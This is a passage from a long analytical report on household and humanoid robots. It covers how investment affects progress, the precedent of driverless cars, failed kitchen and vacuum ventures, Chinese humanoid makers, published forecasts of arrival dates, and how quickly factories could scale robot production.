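The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. 华尔街见闻 reports that Figure's prediction error fell steadily with each doubling of its data. If success rates follow the same pattern, exponential growth in spending produces only steady progress. A company that doubled its spending every year would have ten times as much data after 3.3 years and would gain ten points. If its spending then stopped growing, the next ten points would take 18 years.

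A company can escape this by making each hour of recording cheaper or more useful, rather than simply spending more on the same recordings. If the price of an hour fell from $100 to $10, the step from 60% to 70% would cost about as much as the step before it did. Better training methods can also improve performance at any given amount of data, and robots whose work covers their costs could record data at almost no extra cost.

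Bessemer Venture Partners, an investment firm with a stake in Waymo, says of the field that "capital is the moat". If performance rises logarithmically with data, however, the advantage from capital may be rather small. A company with ten times a rival's data would be only ten points ahead, and the rival could close that gap with a better method.

### How investment can mislead

A robot needs to succeed only once to produce an impressive video. If it succeeds in 10% of attempts, a company that films 22 attempts has about a 90% chance of recording at least one success. An investor who judges by videos can't tell this robot from a reliable one, and may reward the company for filming demonstrations when it should be testing the robot.

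Andrei Danescu, who runs the warehouse-robot company Dexory, told Lichtenberg that "it's really easy for people to pull a demo together". Danescu would rather see a robot that has worked at a hundred sites for a year or two. Dexory stands to benefit from this standard, since its robots already work in warehouses, but the standard is sensible for household robots too.

The annual State of AI report had predicted that investment in humanoids would trail off as companies struggled to find a product that customers wanted. Instead it rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. State of AI's *why we were wrong about humanoids* says that the lack of such a product didn't hold back investment, and that the doubts about putting humanoids to work may still prove right. Rising investment is therefore weak evidence that robots are getting better.

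Companies waste some of the money by keeping data and results from each other. Suppose five companies each spend $1 billion on similar kitchen recordings and share none of them. Together they pay for 50 million hours, but each can train on only 10 million. On the curve above, pooling the data would raise every company's success rate by seven percentage points at no extra cost. Companies also rarely publish failed experiments, so their rivals may pay to repeat them.

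Investors can also favour one design before anybody knows whether it is the best. Brooks, whose company makes wheeled warehouse robots, recalls venture capitalists asking why anyone would bother with them when, they believed, two-legged humanoids would take over most human jobs within two years. Stock market investors have shown a similar preference. F-Prime lists an unprofitable Chinese humanoid maker that was worth about 39 times its annual revenue, while two profitable Chinese makers of cleaning robots were worth about twice theirs.

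Most of the new money has gone to a few companies. F-Prime found that all the growth in 2024 and 2025 came from rounds of more than $50 million, while smaller rounds had been flat for five years. Faisal reports that in 2026 about 80% of the money went into rounds of at least $100 million. Large rounds suit expensive data collection, but they do little for a small team with an unusual idea for a robot hand.

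When a boom ends, good teams can lose their funding along with bad ones. Investment in driverless vehicles outside Asia fell by about four fifths between 2021 and 2023. Anyone who had planned a ten-year programme in 2021 had to finish it with much less money or find an owner who didn't depend on the market.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the most useful precedent, because investors have funded them long enough to see results. In 2004 the American defence research agency DARPA offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself across the Mojave Desert. The best entry covered about 12 kilometres of a course more than 200 kilometres long. A year later, five vehicles finished a similar course, and in 2007 six completed a race through mock city streets.

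Google hired several people from the winning teams and started its own project in 2009. According to a court filing, it had spent $1.1 billion on the technology by the end of 2015. The project became Waymo, which opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week by November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

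It took 15 years to get from the first successful desert race to a small public service, and six more to make it large. Waymo's early prototypes could handle most ordinary driving. Much of the remaining time went into handling rare situations, which engineers mostly find by driving more, and into persuading regulators and the public one city at a time.

Other companies tried to catch up by spending more money in less time. The consulting firm McKinsey estimated that the industry had raised about $100 billion by 2022. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on its subsidiary Cruise from 2016. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian who had already been hit by another vehicle, and California suspended the company's permits. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Ford and Volkswagen had already closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022.

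The history fits the idea of fixed steps quite well. Cruise spent far more by 2024 than Google had by 2015, but it couldn't buy the years of driving experience Waymo already had. A patient owner also helped, since Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded Waymo through the slump of 2022 and 2023. Waymo's largest round, $16 billion in 2026, came after the service worked, so it can't explain that success.

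Waymo's success is only one example, however, and the company had advantages other than patience, including Google's researchers and maps. Household robots also differ from cars in ways that could make money more or less effective. Companies can test a slow robot arm in a rented flat without endangering anyone, so they can run many more early trials. But a household robot has to do dozens of jobs rather than just one.

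### Two research programmes that closed

OpenAI and Google both gave up on large robot projects shortly before investment in robotics surged. In 2019 OpenAI showed a robot hand that could turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube, with a conventional program deciding which faces to turn. The hand had practiced in simulation for the equivalent of about 13,000 years, and it solved the hardest scrambles 20% of the time.

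OpenAI disbanded its robotics team in 2020. Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led it, later explained that the company could make faster progress in fields where data was plentiful. OpenAI had plenty of money, having received $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, but chose to spend it on language models.

OpenAI's decision to stop work on the robot hand was probably right, even for robotics. Six years later, its general model GPT-6 Astra beat every specialised policy on one public robot leaderboard, apparently after training on video and teleoperation recordings as well as text. The company is now hiring roboticists again, Dina reports. If it had spent those years and billions on the hand instead, the hand might have learned to solve the cube every time but still been unable to do household tasks such as washing a pan.

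Everyday Robots, a project of Google's parent company, Alphabet, aimed more directly at general-purpose robots. Over about seven years it built more than 100 one-armed robots on wheels, which sorted rubbish and wiped tables in Google's offices. It had not sold a household robot when Alphabet closed it as a separate business in early 2023, during a round of cost cuts.

Everyday Robots failed as a business, and someone who had invested only in it would have lost everything, but it was very useful as research. Google's researchers used 13 of its robots for 17 months to record about 130,000 demonstrations, which became the training data for RT-1 and later for RT-2. Some of the researchers then left to found Physical Intelligence. The rest of the field gained data, trained people and a method that nearly every company now uses.

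### Robot kitchens and robot vacuums

Heavy investment in kitchen start-ups hasn't made up for machines that do too little of the job. Zume, a Californian company, used robots to spread sauce and move pizzas into ovens, and planned to bake the pizzas in trucks on the way to the customer. The investment company SoftBank put in $375 million in 2018. Zume had trouble keeping melted cheese in place in a moving truck, stopped making pizza in 2020 and closed in 2023.

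Chowbotics made a machine that assembled salads from canisters. Staff still had to wash and chop the vegetables, fill the canisters and clean the machine. The delivery company DoorDash bought Chowbotics in 2021 and closed it the next year. We can learn little from this failure about robots with learned policies, because the machine mostly repeated fixed movements. It does suggest that automating the easiest part of cooking may not save enough labour to pay for the rest of the research.

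iRobot had the opposite problem, since it had a household product that people wanted. Brooks co-founded the company in 1990, and it sold more than 50 million robots, mainly Roomba vacuum cleaners. In 2022 Amazon agreed to buy it for $1.7 billion, but the companies abandoned the deal in January 2024 because European regulators were likely to block it. iRobot was by then losing sales to cheaper Chinese vacuums. It filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, and its Chinese manufacturer, Picea, took it over.

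F-Prime lists two Chinese robot vacuum companies with annual revenues of $2.8 billion and $2.5 billion, growing by 19% and 74%, so a weak market doesn't explain iRobot's problems. Yet two decades of Roomba sales never led to a robot that could pick up a sock. Competition on price left iRobot with little to spend on long-term research, and vacuums map rooms but don't record how to handle objects. Success with a narrow household robot therefore doesn't automatically pay for a general one or supply its data.

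### China's humanoid makers

In China, the government has added its own money. Reuters reported in May 2025, in *China's AI-powered humanoid robots aim to transform manufacturing*, that the state had allocated more than $20 billion to the sector over the previous year. State purchases of humanoids and related technology rose from 4.7 million yuan in 2023 to 214 million yuan (about $30 million) in 2024. Private investors followed, and Chinese funding for robotics has overtaken American funding, according to the headline of Liao (2026), *China robot capital surges past US in global VC boom*.

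Corporate investment has produced more robots at lower prices. Companies worldwide, led by Chinese makers, shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, according to HumanoidMegaHub. But few of the new buyers wanted the robots for housework, so the shipments are better evidence of progress in manufacturing than in skill.

In November 2025 China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned of a bubble in humanoid robots. The country had more than 150 makers, many with very similar products, and the agency worried that these products would flood the market and crowd out research. Investors have since had doubts too. Shares in the robot maker Unitree fell by more than 18% the day after it was listed in August 2026, according to a 华尔街见闻 headline. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, admitted that practical use would take time.

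Subsidies could still speed progress if they leave the surviving companies with cheap motors and experienced suppliers, much as the makers of driverless cars benefited from lidar that had already become cheap. They would help household robots less if 150 companies spent the money on making robots dance.

### Whether investors followed the methods or created them

Investors may have arrived when the methods began to work. In F-Prime's figures, humanoids and general robot models attracted a total of only $0.6 billion from 2021 to 2023, yet most companies now use methods from those years or earlier. In 2023 a group led by Tony Zhao, then a student at Stanford, built a two-armed teleoperation system called ALOHA for about $20,000. It learned tasks such as slotting a battery into a device from ten minutes of demonstrations, and succeeded 80 to 90% of the time. Investment rose roughly twentyfold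 in the next two years, and Zhao later co-founded Sunday.

The other interpretation is that corporate money made the methods work. RT-2 depended on Google's fleet of robots and on a large model trained at great expense for other purposes. Figure reports that pretraining on its recordings of people raised the success rate on whole chores from 9% to 56%. On this view, ALOHA was a promising result that would have stayed in the laboratory without money to extend it.

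The order of events suggests that both readings are partly right. Small teams found several of the methods cheaply, and large companies then made them work in more places. If so, investment speeds progress more after a method works than before, which would explain why OpenAI's 13,000 years of simulated practice achieved so little in 2019 and Figure's recordings achieved so much in 2026.

A direct test would be to train a 2023 method on the data available in 2026, and a 2026 method on the data available in 2023, then try both on the same chores with the same robot. Most of the progress would be due to spending on data if the old method with new data did nearly as well as today's best policies, and to ideas if the new method with old data did. Companies have the data and old methods to run this test, but little reason to publish the result.

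Changes in funding that have nothing to do with robots would also be informative. For example, higher interest rates helped cut venture investment in 2022, and some Chinese cities introduced subsidies earlier than others. If robots later improved more where the money had gone, on tests the companies didn't choose, this would be good evidence that the money caused the improvement. Too few companies currently take the same test for anyone to make this comparison.

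### Why Brooks expects much of the money to be lost

Brooks describes the billions of dollars that investors and technology companies are spending to train humanoids as "donated". The word reflects two expectations. He thinks most of the training won't produce dexterity, because video doesn't record touch. He also predicts that in fifteen years there will be plenty of robots called humanoids, but they will look like neither people nor today's machines. If he is right, a company that has built its factory, safety case and software around two legs would have to replace much of what it paid for.

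His experience gives this some weight. He has worked on humanoids since 1992, and Rethink Robotics, which he founded in 2008, sold thousands of robots with humanlike features to factories and laboratories before it ran out of money in 2018. But he competes with the humanoid makers for investment, and robots without touch sensors have since done several chores that he had cited as examples of the dexterity they lacked.

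He could be right that investors will lose money even if he is wrong about touch. Investors can lose money while the technology improves, either because too many companies build the same thing or because a rival's cheaper version wins. How much this would set back household robots depends on what the money had bought. A wheeled robot with three fingers could still learn from a million hours of kitchen video, but a production line for robot ankles wouldn't help anyone build it.

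## When forecasters expect household robots, and how past forecasts fared

Anyone who invests in household robots is also betting on a date, and published dates run from 2027 to the 2040s. Some of the forecasters really disagree about robots, but others are predicting different events. A household robot could arrive in at least four senses:

- Laboratory demonstration: a robot does the chores a few times while its makers film it.
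- Working product: households use the robot without a remote operator.
- Profitable deployment: the robot earns more than it costs to build, run and repair.
- Wide use: a large share of homes have one.

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks blames many bad forecasts on people who confuse the speeds of four processes. A new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Hype can build within months. Mass adoption of a well-engineered product takes 20 years or more for software, and longer for hardware. A technology has to be in use at scale for more than 50 years before it reshapes the economy.

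His examples include Linux, a free operating system that dates from 1991. Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. He also recalls a 1987 talk that showed a car driving itself near Munich.

Brooks chose these examples, and chatbots don't fit the pattern. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT within three years of its launch, and a speaker on Epoch AI's podcast about AI in 2040 describes AI's spread so far as extraordinarily fast. But chatbot users already owned a phone or a computer, while manufacturers have to build each household robot, so Brooks's longer estimate for hardware is more relevant.

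### What robot makers and sceptics expect

Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence gave one of the earliest arrival dates for a complete household robot. In a September 2025 interview by Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Levine described a robot that follows standing orders, such as dinner at six and laundry on Saturdays, for six months or a year. He first said this would take "single-digit" years. When Patel pressed him for a number, he gave five as a good median, which means 2030.

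Levine also hoped that a robot would be doing something useful for real customers within one or two years. This has arguably happened, since Weave's robots fold customers' clothes in a laundromat using his company's model.

Patel asked why household robots wouldn't take as long as driverless cars. Levine answered that perception works much better than it did in 2009, and that language models now supply some common sense, such as what a "slippery floor" sign implies. A robot can also break a dish and learn from it, while a car can't safely learn from a crash. This is a good reason to expect quick progress with dishes and laundry, but a weaker one for frying food. Levine says the remaining problems need a new combination of known ideas, but admits that finding it could be as hard as inventing something new.

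Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA, said in March 2025 that humanoid robots were a "few years" away from wide use. He expected factories to use them first, so his forecast was not about homes. NVIDIA sells chips to robot companies, and Levine co-founded one, so both men benefit if investors expect robots soon.

Brooks, who sells wheeled warehouse robots, wrote in September 2025 that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. In March 2025, he had predicted that the dexterity of robots in use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. In 2018, he was more hopeful about a robot that can get around almost any American home, forecasting a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035.

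By mid-2026 Brooks thought the two product dates were in danger, because companies were showing their robots in "movie sets" with wide, clear walkways. Figure's test in 30 rented homes, published that September, partly addresses this concern, but the homes were tidy and the test didn't measure whether the robot could get around a whole house.

Fortune (2026) reports that Elon Musk aims to sell Tesla's Optimus to the public by the end of 2027, although he has warned that the rollout will be "agonizingly slow". It calls the household humanoid "a 2040s story" and cites projections that warehouses, carmakers and other manufacturers will account for 72% of humanoid installations by 2027. That projection already looks doubtful, because most of the growth in 2026 came from theme parks, shops and other public venues.

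Several of these forecasts could be right at the same time. A robot might run one house for six months in 2030, humanoids might first become profitable in 2036, and most homes might get one in the late 2040s. But Levine and Brooks disagree about how quickly robot hands will improve. A robot that can cook dinner every night in 2030 would need far more dexterity than Brooks expects by 2036, unless simple grippers turn out to be enough.

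### Forecasting sites

Forecasting sites define the event more exactly. Metaculus combines many people's forecasts into one estimate, while on Manifold people bet play money.

The forecasts depend heavily on how each question defines a household robot. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* is about a robot that costs less than $20,000 and can learn new tasks from video. Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* requires a robot to succeed at least 95% of the time and take no more than about five times as long as a person. Independent reviews or case studies have to confirm this in real homes. But the robot has to do only five of six kinds of chore, so it could qualify without being able to cook.

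*Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* sets a much harder test. The robot has to prepare at least twenty non-trivial dishes, work in at least three kitchens it has never encountered, and fail no more than 1% of the time.

| Event | Forecast | When | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General-purpose robot under $20,000 that learns from video, before 2030 | 74% | July 2026 | Metaculus |
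| Reliable general household robot, before 2030 | 49% | December 2025 | *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* |
| Reliable general household robot | August 2032 (range April 2029 to June 2038) | October 2025 | Metaculus |
| Competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, before 2030 | 26% | July 2025 | Metaculus |
| Tesla robots available to American consumers | May 2029 | October 2025 | Metaculus |
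| General-purpose robots that can build a small house by themselves | August 2032 | December 2026 | Metaculus |

Most of these forecasts are out of date because they predate Figure's test in unfamiliar homes and GPT-6 Astra's win over specialised robot policies. The forecast for a robot under $20,000 rose from 45% in October 2025 to 74% nine months later. By contrast, the Manifold question fell from 67% in January 2025 to 49% in December, although robots improved over that period. One trader attributed the fall to longer AI timelines in general.

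The house-building date is hard to take seriously. It comes from only 16 forecasters, and it is the same date a different group had given a year earlier for a household robot, even though a robot that can build a house should be able to do most housework easily. For readers who mainly want a robot to make dinner, the 26% is the most relevant figure.

### Researchers expected laundry before mathematics

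Surveys of AI researchers show how badly experts can misjudge which tasks are hard. Alexander recounts in *Through a Glass Darkly* that Katja Grace emailed leading AI scientists in 2016 and 352 of them answered. The survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), covered physical and mental tasks. The dates below are those by which the typical respondent gave AI a 50% chance of success.

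| Task | Forecast in 2016 | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee | About 2022 | Robots fold well but are still much slower |
| Write a good high-school essay | About 2026 | Language models could do it by about 2023 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | About 2060 | AI systems did it by 2026 |

The researchers were too optimistic about laundry and more than thirty years too pessimistic about mathematics. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a follow-up survey from 2019, in which the median forecasts again put folding laundry (five years) before human-level translation (ten years). But only three people answered the laundry question, with forecasts of two, five and ten years, and the nine translation forecasts ranged from one year to 200.

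Experts were still underestimating AI's progress in mathematics in November 2025. The panel in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Mathematicians had an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, only a year later.

The laundry forecast is too narrow to show that robots will always arrive later than experts expect. It covered one task and required human speed, which matters little in a home. Survey answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the combined forecast in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For machines that could do every occupation, the date was 2116. A machine that can do every task can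 do every job, so the technology can't explain the 69-year gap.

In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected "weakly general" AI in September 2027 and general AI in November 2030. General AI requires a robot that can assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, according to a copy of the criteria on Longterm Wiki. That forecast's criteria also include harder mental tests, so the three-year gap doesn't measure only how much longer forecasters expect physical skill to take.

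### Products came late and demonstrations came early

In July 2024, Musk said that Tesla would have useful humanoid robots working in its own factories in 2025, and that he hoped for high production for other companies in 2026. That second date has since slipped to about the end of 2027. 1X promised to put its NEO robot in homes during 2026 and has less than a month left to do so.

In April 2024 the investor Chamath Palihapitiya predicted on a podcast that a domestic robot would be available for about $1,000 a month within two or three years, according to the prediction tracker All-In Predictions (2025). 1X offers its NEO robot for less, at $499 a month, but a robot that washes the dishes and does the laundry by itself looks unlikely by April 2027. Another speaker on the same podcast expected such a robot to take more than five years, which looks like the better forecast so far.

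Older forecasts are harder to score because they were vague. Juniper Research predicted that more than one in ten American households would have a robot by 2020 (Siegel, 2015, *Robots to reside in more than 1 in 10 American households*). Robot vacuums count as consumer robots, so this forecast could have come true without any progress in general-purpose machines. In 2016 a Stanford panel predicted faster growth in home robots over the next fifteen years, partly because phone-chip makers were selling cheap, powerful processors (AI100's *Home Robots 2030 (Annotated)*). The chips improved enormously, but most robots in homes still only clean floors.

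Brooks has a much better record, but the form of his predictions helps him. A prediction that something will happen "no earlier than 2028" is correct even if it happens in 2100. He counts his 2028 prediction for robots that help elderly people wash and get out of bed as a success, while saying that the real date is much further away. He says he has been slightly too optimistic overall. His forecast for dexterous robot hands is more informative because it also gives a latest date. He expected them to become generally available between 2030 and 2040, adding "I hope!"

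Demonstrations have often arrived earlier than forecast. Holson designed his 15 chores partly as a prediction. He told Scientific American he had expected robots to do some of the easiest within a month or two, most of the rest in the following six months, and the hardest after a year to a year and a half. Physical Intelligence's robots did most of the 15 within about three and a half months. Holson used to think home robots were at least 15 years away, and now says at least six.

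He didn't cut his estimate further because a product can come long after a video. He points out that Waymo's cars were driving on roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.

The record of past forecasts therefore suggests that first demonstrations will come earlier than sceptics predict, and sales later than companies predict. This is only a rough guide, because people remember bold promises better than cautious ones, and nobody has compiled a complete list of both.

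### How fast factories could build robots

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how quickly factories could respond if a company had a robot policy good enough for housework tomorrow. It puts humanoid production in 2025 at about 16,000, doubling every six months. If this continued, production in 2031 would reach roughly 75 million, but Denain and Rivière don't trust the trend, because it starts from a tiny number and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing.

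They looked instead at what happened to other industries after a sudden jump in demand:

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 times | 4.65 times |
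| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 times | 1.7 times |

From the most comparable cases, they conclude that a shock multiplies the yearly growth factor by about 1.4 to 2.2. They then imagine that robots become very useful at the end of 2027, when factories are making 200,000 humanoids a year and production is doubling every nine months. That is growth of 2.5 times a year, which the shock would raise to between 3.5 and 5.5 times. Three years later, yearly production would be

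200,000 × 3.5³ ≈ 9 million to 200,000 × 5.5³ ≈ 33 million,

which they round to between 10 and 30 million.

The supply of factories and parts would probably keep production below that. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an American car plant can take only six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, and 40,000 to 120,000 workers to run them.

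The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid needs six, so that is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year if humanoid makers bought all of them. Cameras, batteries and most other parts are far more plentiful.

After allowing for these limits, Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual luck. The limits might be tighter for household robots, because hands with many joints could at least triple the number of reducers per robot. Simple grippers would avoid this increase, and a wheeled base would need fewer reducers because it has no knees or ankles.

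Some sales forecasts are hard to reconcile. Bank of America expects shipments of 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, according to Fortune. If shipments grow at a steady rate, they would total about 2.4 million over the five years. Yet in October 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected sales of almost 3.5 million for domestic tasks alone before 2031. Even Bank of America's forecast for 2026 looks too high. Companies shipped about 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of the year, so they would have to ship 52,000 in the last three, more than three times as many as in the previous quarter.

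### Why a good policy would not fill homes at once

A company can copy a robot policy to a million machines overnight, but the machines also wear out. If factories make P robots a year and each lasts L years, the number in use can't stay above

N = P × L.

If factories made 3 million robots a year, all for American homes, and each robot lasted five years, at most 15 million would be in use at once, enough for about one household in nine. If each lasted 18 months, at most 4.5 million would be in use, enough for one in 29. Durability therefore affects how many homes have a robot as much as factory capacity does.

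Households would also have to compete with businesses for robots. A commenter on the Manifold question argues that suppliers will rent robots to businesses first, because a robot that can do housework can do more valuable work elsewhere. A hotel might use a robot for 16 hours a day and a family for two, so the hotel could pay much more per month. The commenter thinks businesses could take decades to get enough robots. That seems too long if production grows as quickly as Denain and Rivière think it could.

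Useful robots can also spread slowly for more mundane reasons. A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* visited Starship's pavement delivery robots at a university and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company had grown a lot, but its robots were still not everywhere. The speaker couldn't say exactly why, but suspected a mixture of reliability, repairs, human labour and thin profit margins. Household robots would need more repairs than wheeled delivery robots, and they would be scattered across a city in separate homes.

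Todd is more optimistic in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, mainly because robots get cheaper as production grows. He assumes that humanoids cost $100,000 each and that every doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%, so reaching $20,000 would take about seven doublings. Some humanoids already cost less than that, so price may not be the main obstacle for long.

### Results that should change the estimate

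The most useful number to follow is probably the share of whole chores that a robot fails to complete in unfamiliar homes without help. It was 44% for Figure's Helix 2.5 in September 2026. If it halves every h years, then t years later it will be

44% × 2^(−t/h).

If failures halved every year, they would fall to 5%, the limit in the Manifold question, in late 2029 and to 1% in early 2032. If they halved every two years, the dates would be about the end of 2032 and mid-2037. Failures may not fall this regularly, and Figure tested only three chores, none of them in a kitchen. Still, repeating the test in September 2027 would help to distinguish the two rates, because failures would be at 22% with the faster rate and 31% with the slower one.

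The other thresholds below are rougher judgements.

| Measure | Position in late 2026 | Reason to expect robots sooner | Reason to expect them later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole chores failed in unfamiliar homes | 44% | 22% or less by September 2027 | 31% or more by then |
| Chores with no training of their own | No good measurement | Half of a random list completed in an outside test | Every chore still needs its own fine-tuning in 2028 |
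| Human help | About 8% of working time in a laundromat | Less than 1% of working time in homes | Operators still do many of the chores in 2028 |
| Cooking | A burger, with an operator's guidance | An unaided dinner in several unfamiliar kitchens | No such dinner by the end of 2028 |
| Paying households | No announced NEO deliveries | 10,000 still paying after a year | Fewer than 1,000 by the end of 2027 |
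| Working life | NEO's rated parts might last 18 months in heavy use | A five-year warranty that covers the hands | Routine replacement of hands within two years |
| Planetary reducers | Enough for 500,000 humanoids a year | Enough for 2 million by 2028 | Little growth by 2028 |

Speed matters less than the ability to handle new homes, objects and tasks. Epoch AI found that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but considered this ability the main bottleneck. A robot that became twice as fast but still needed training for every new chore would save its owner little extra work. A robot that could cook an unfamiliar dish in an unfamiliar kitchen would be a much better reason to expect household robots soon, even if it took all afternoon.
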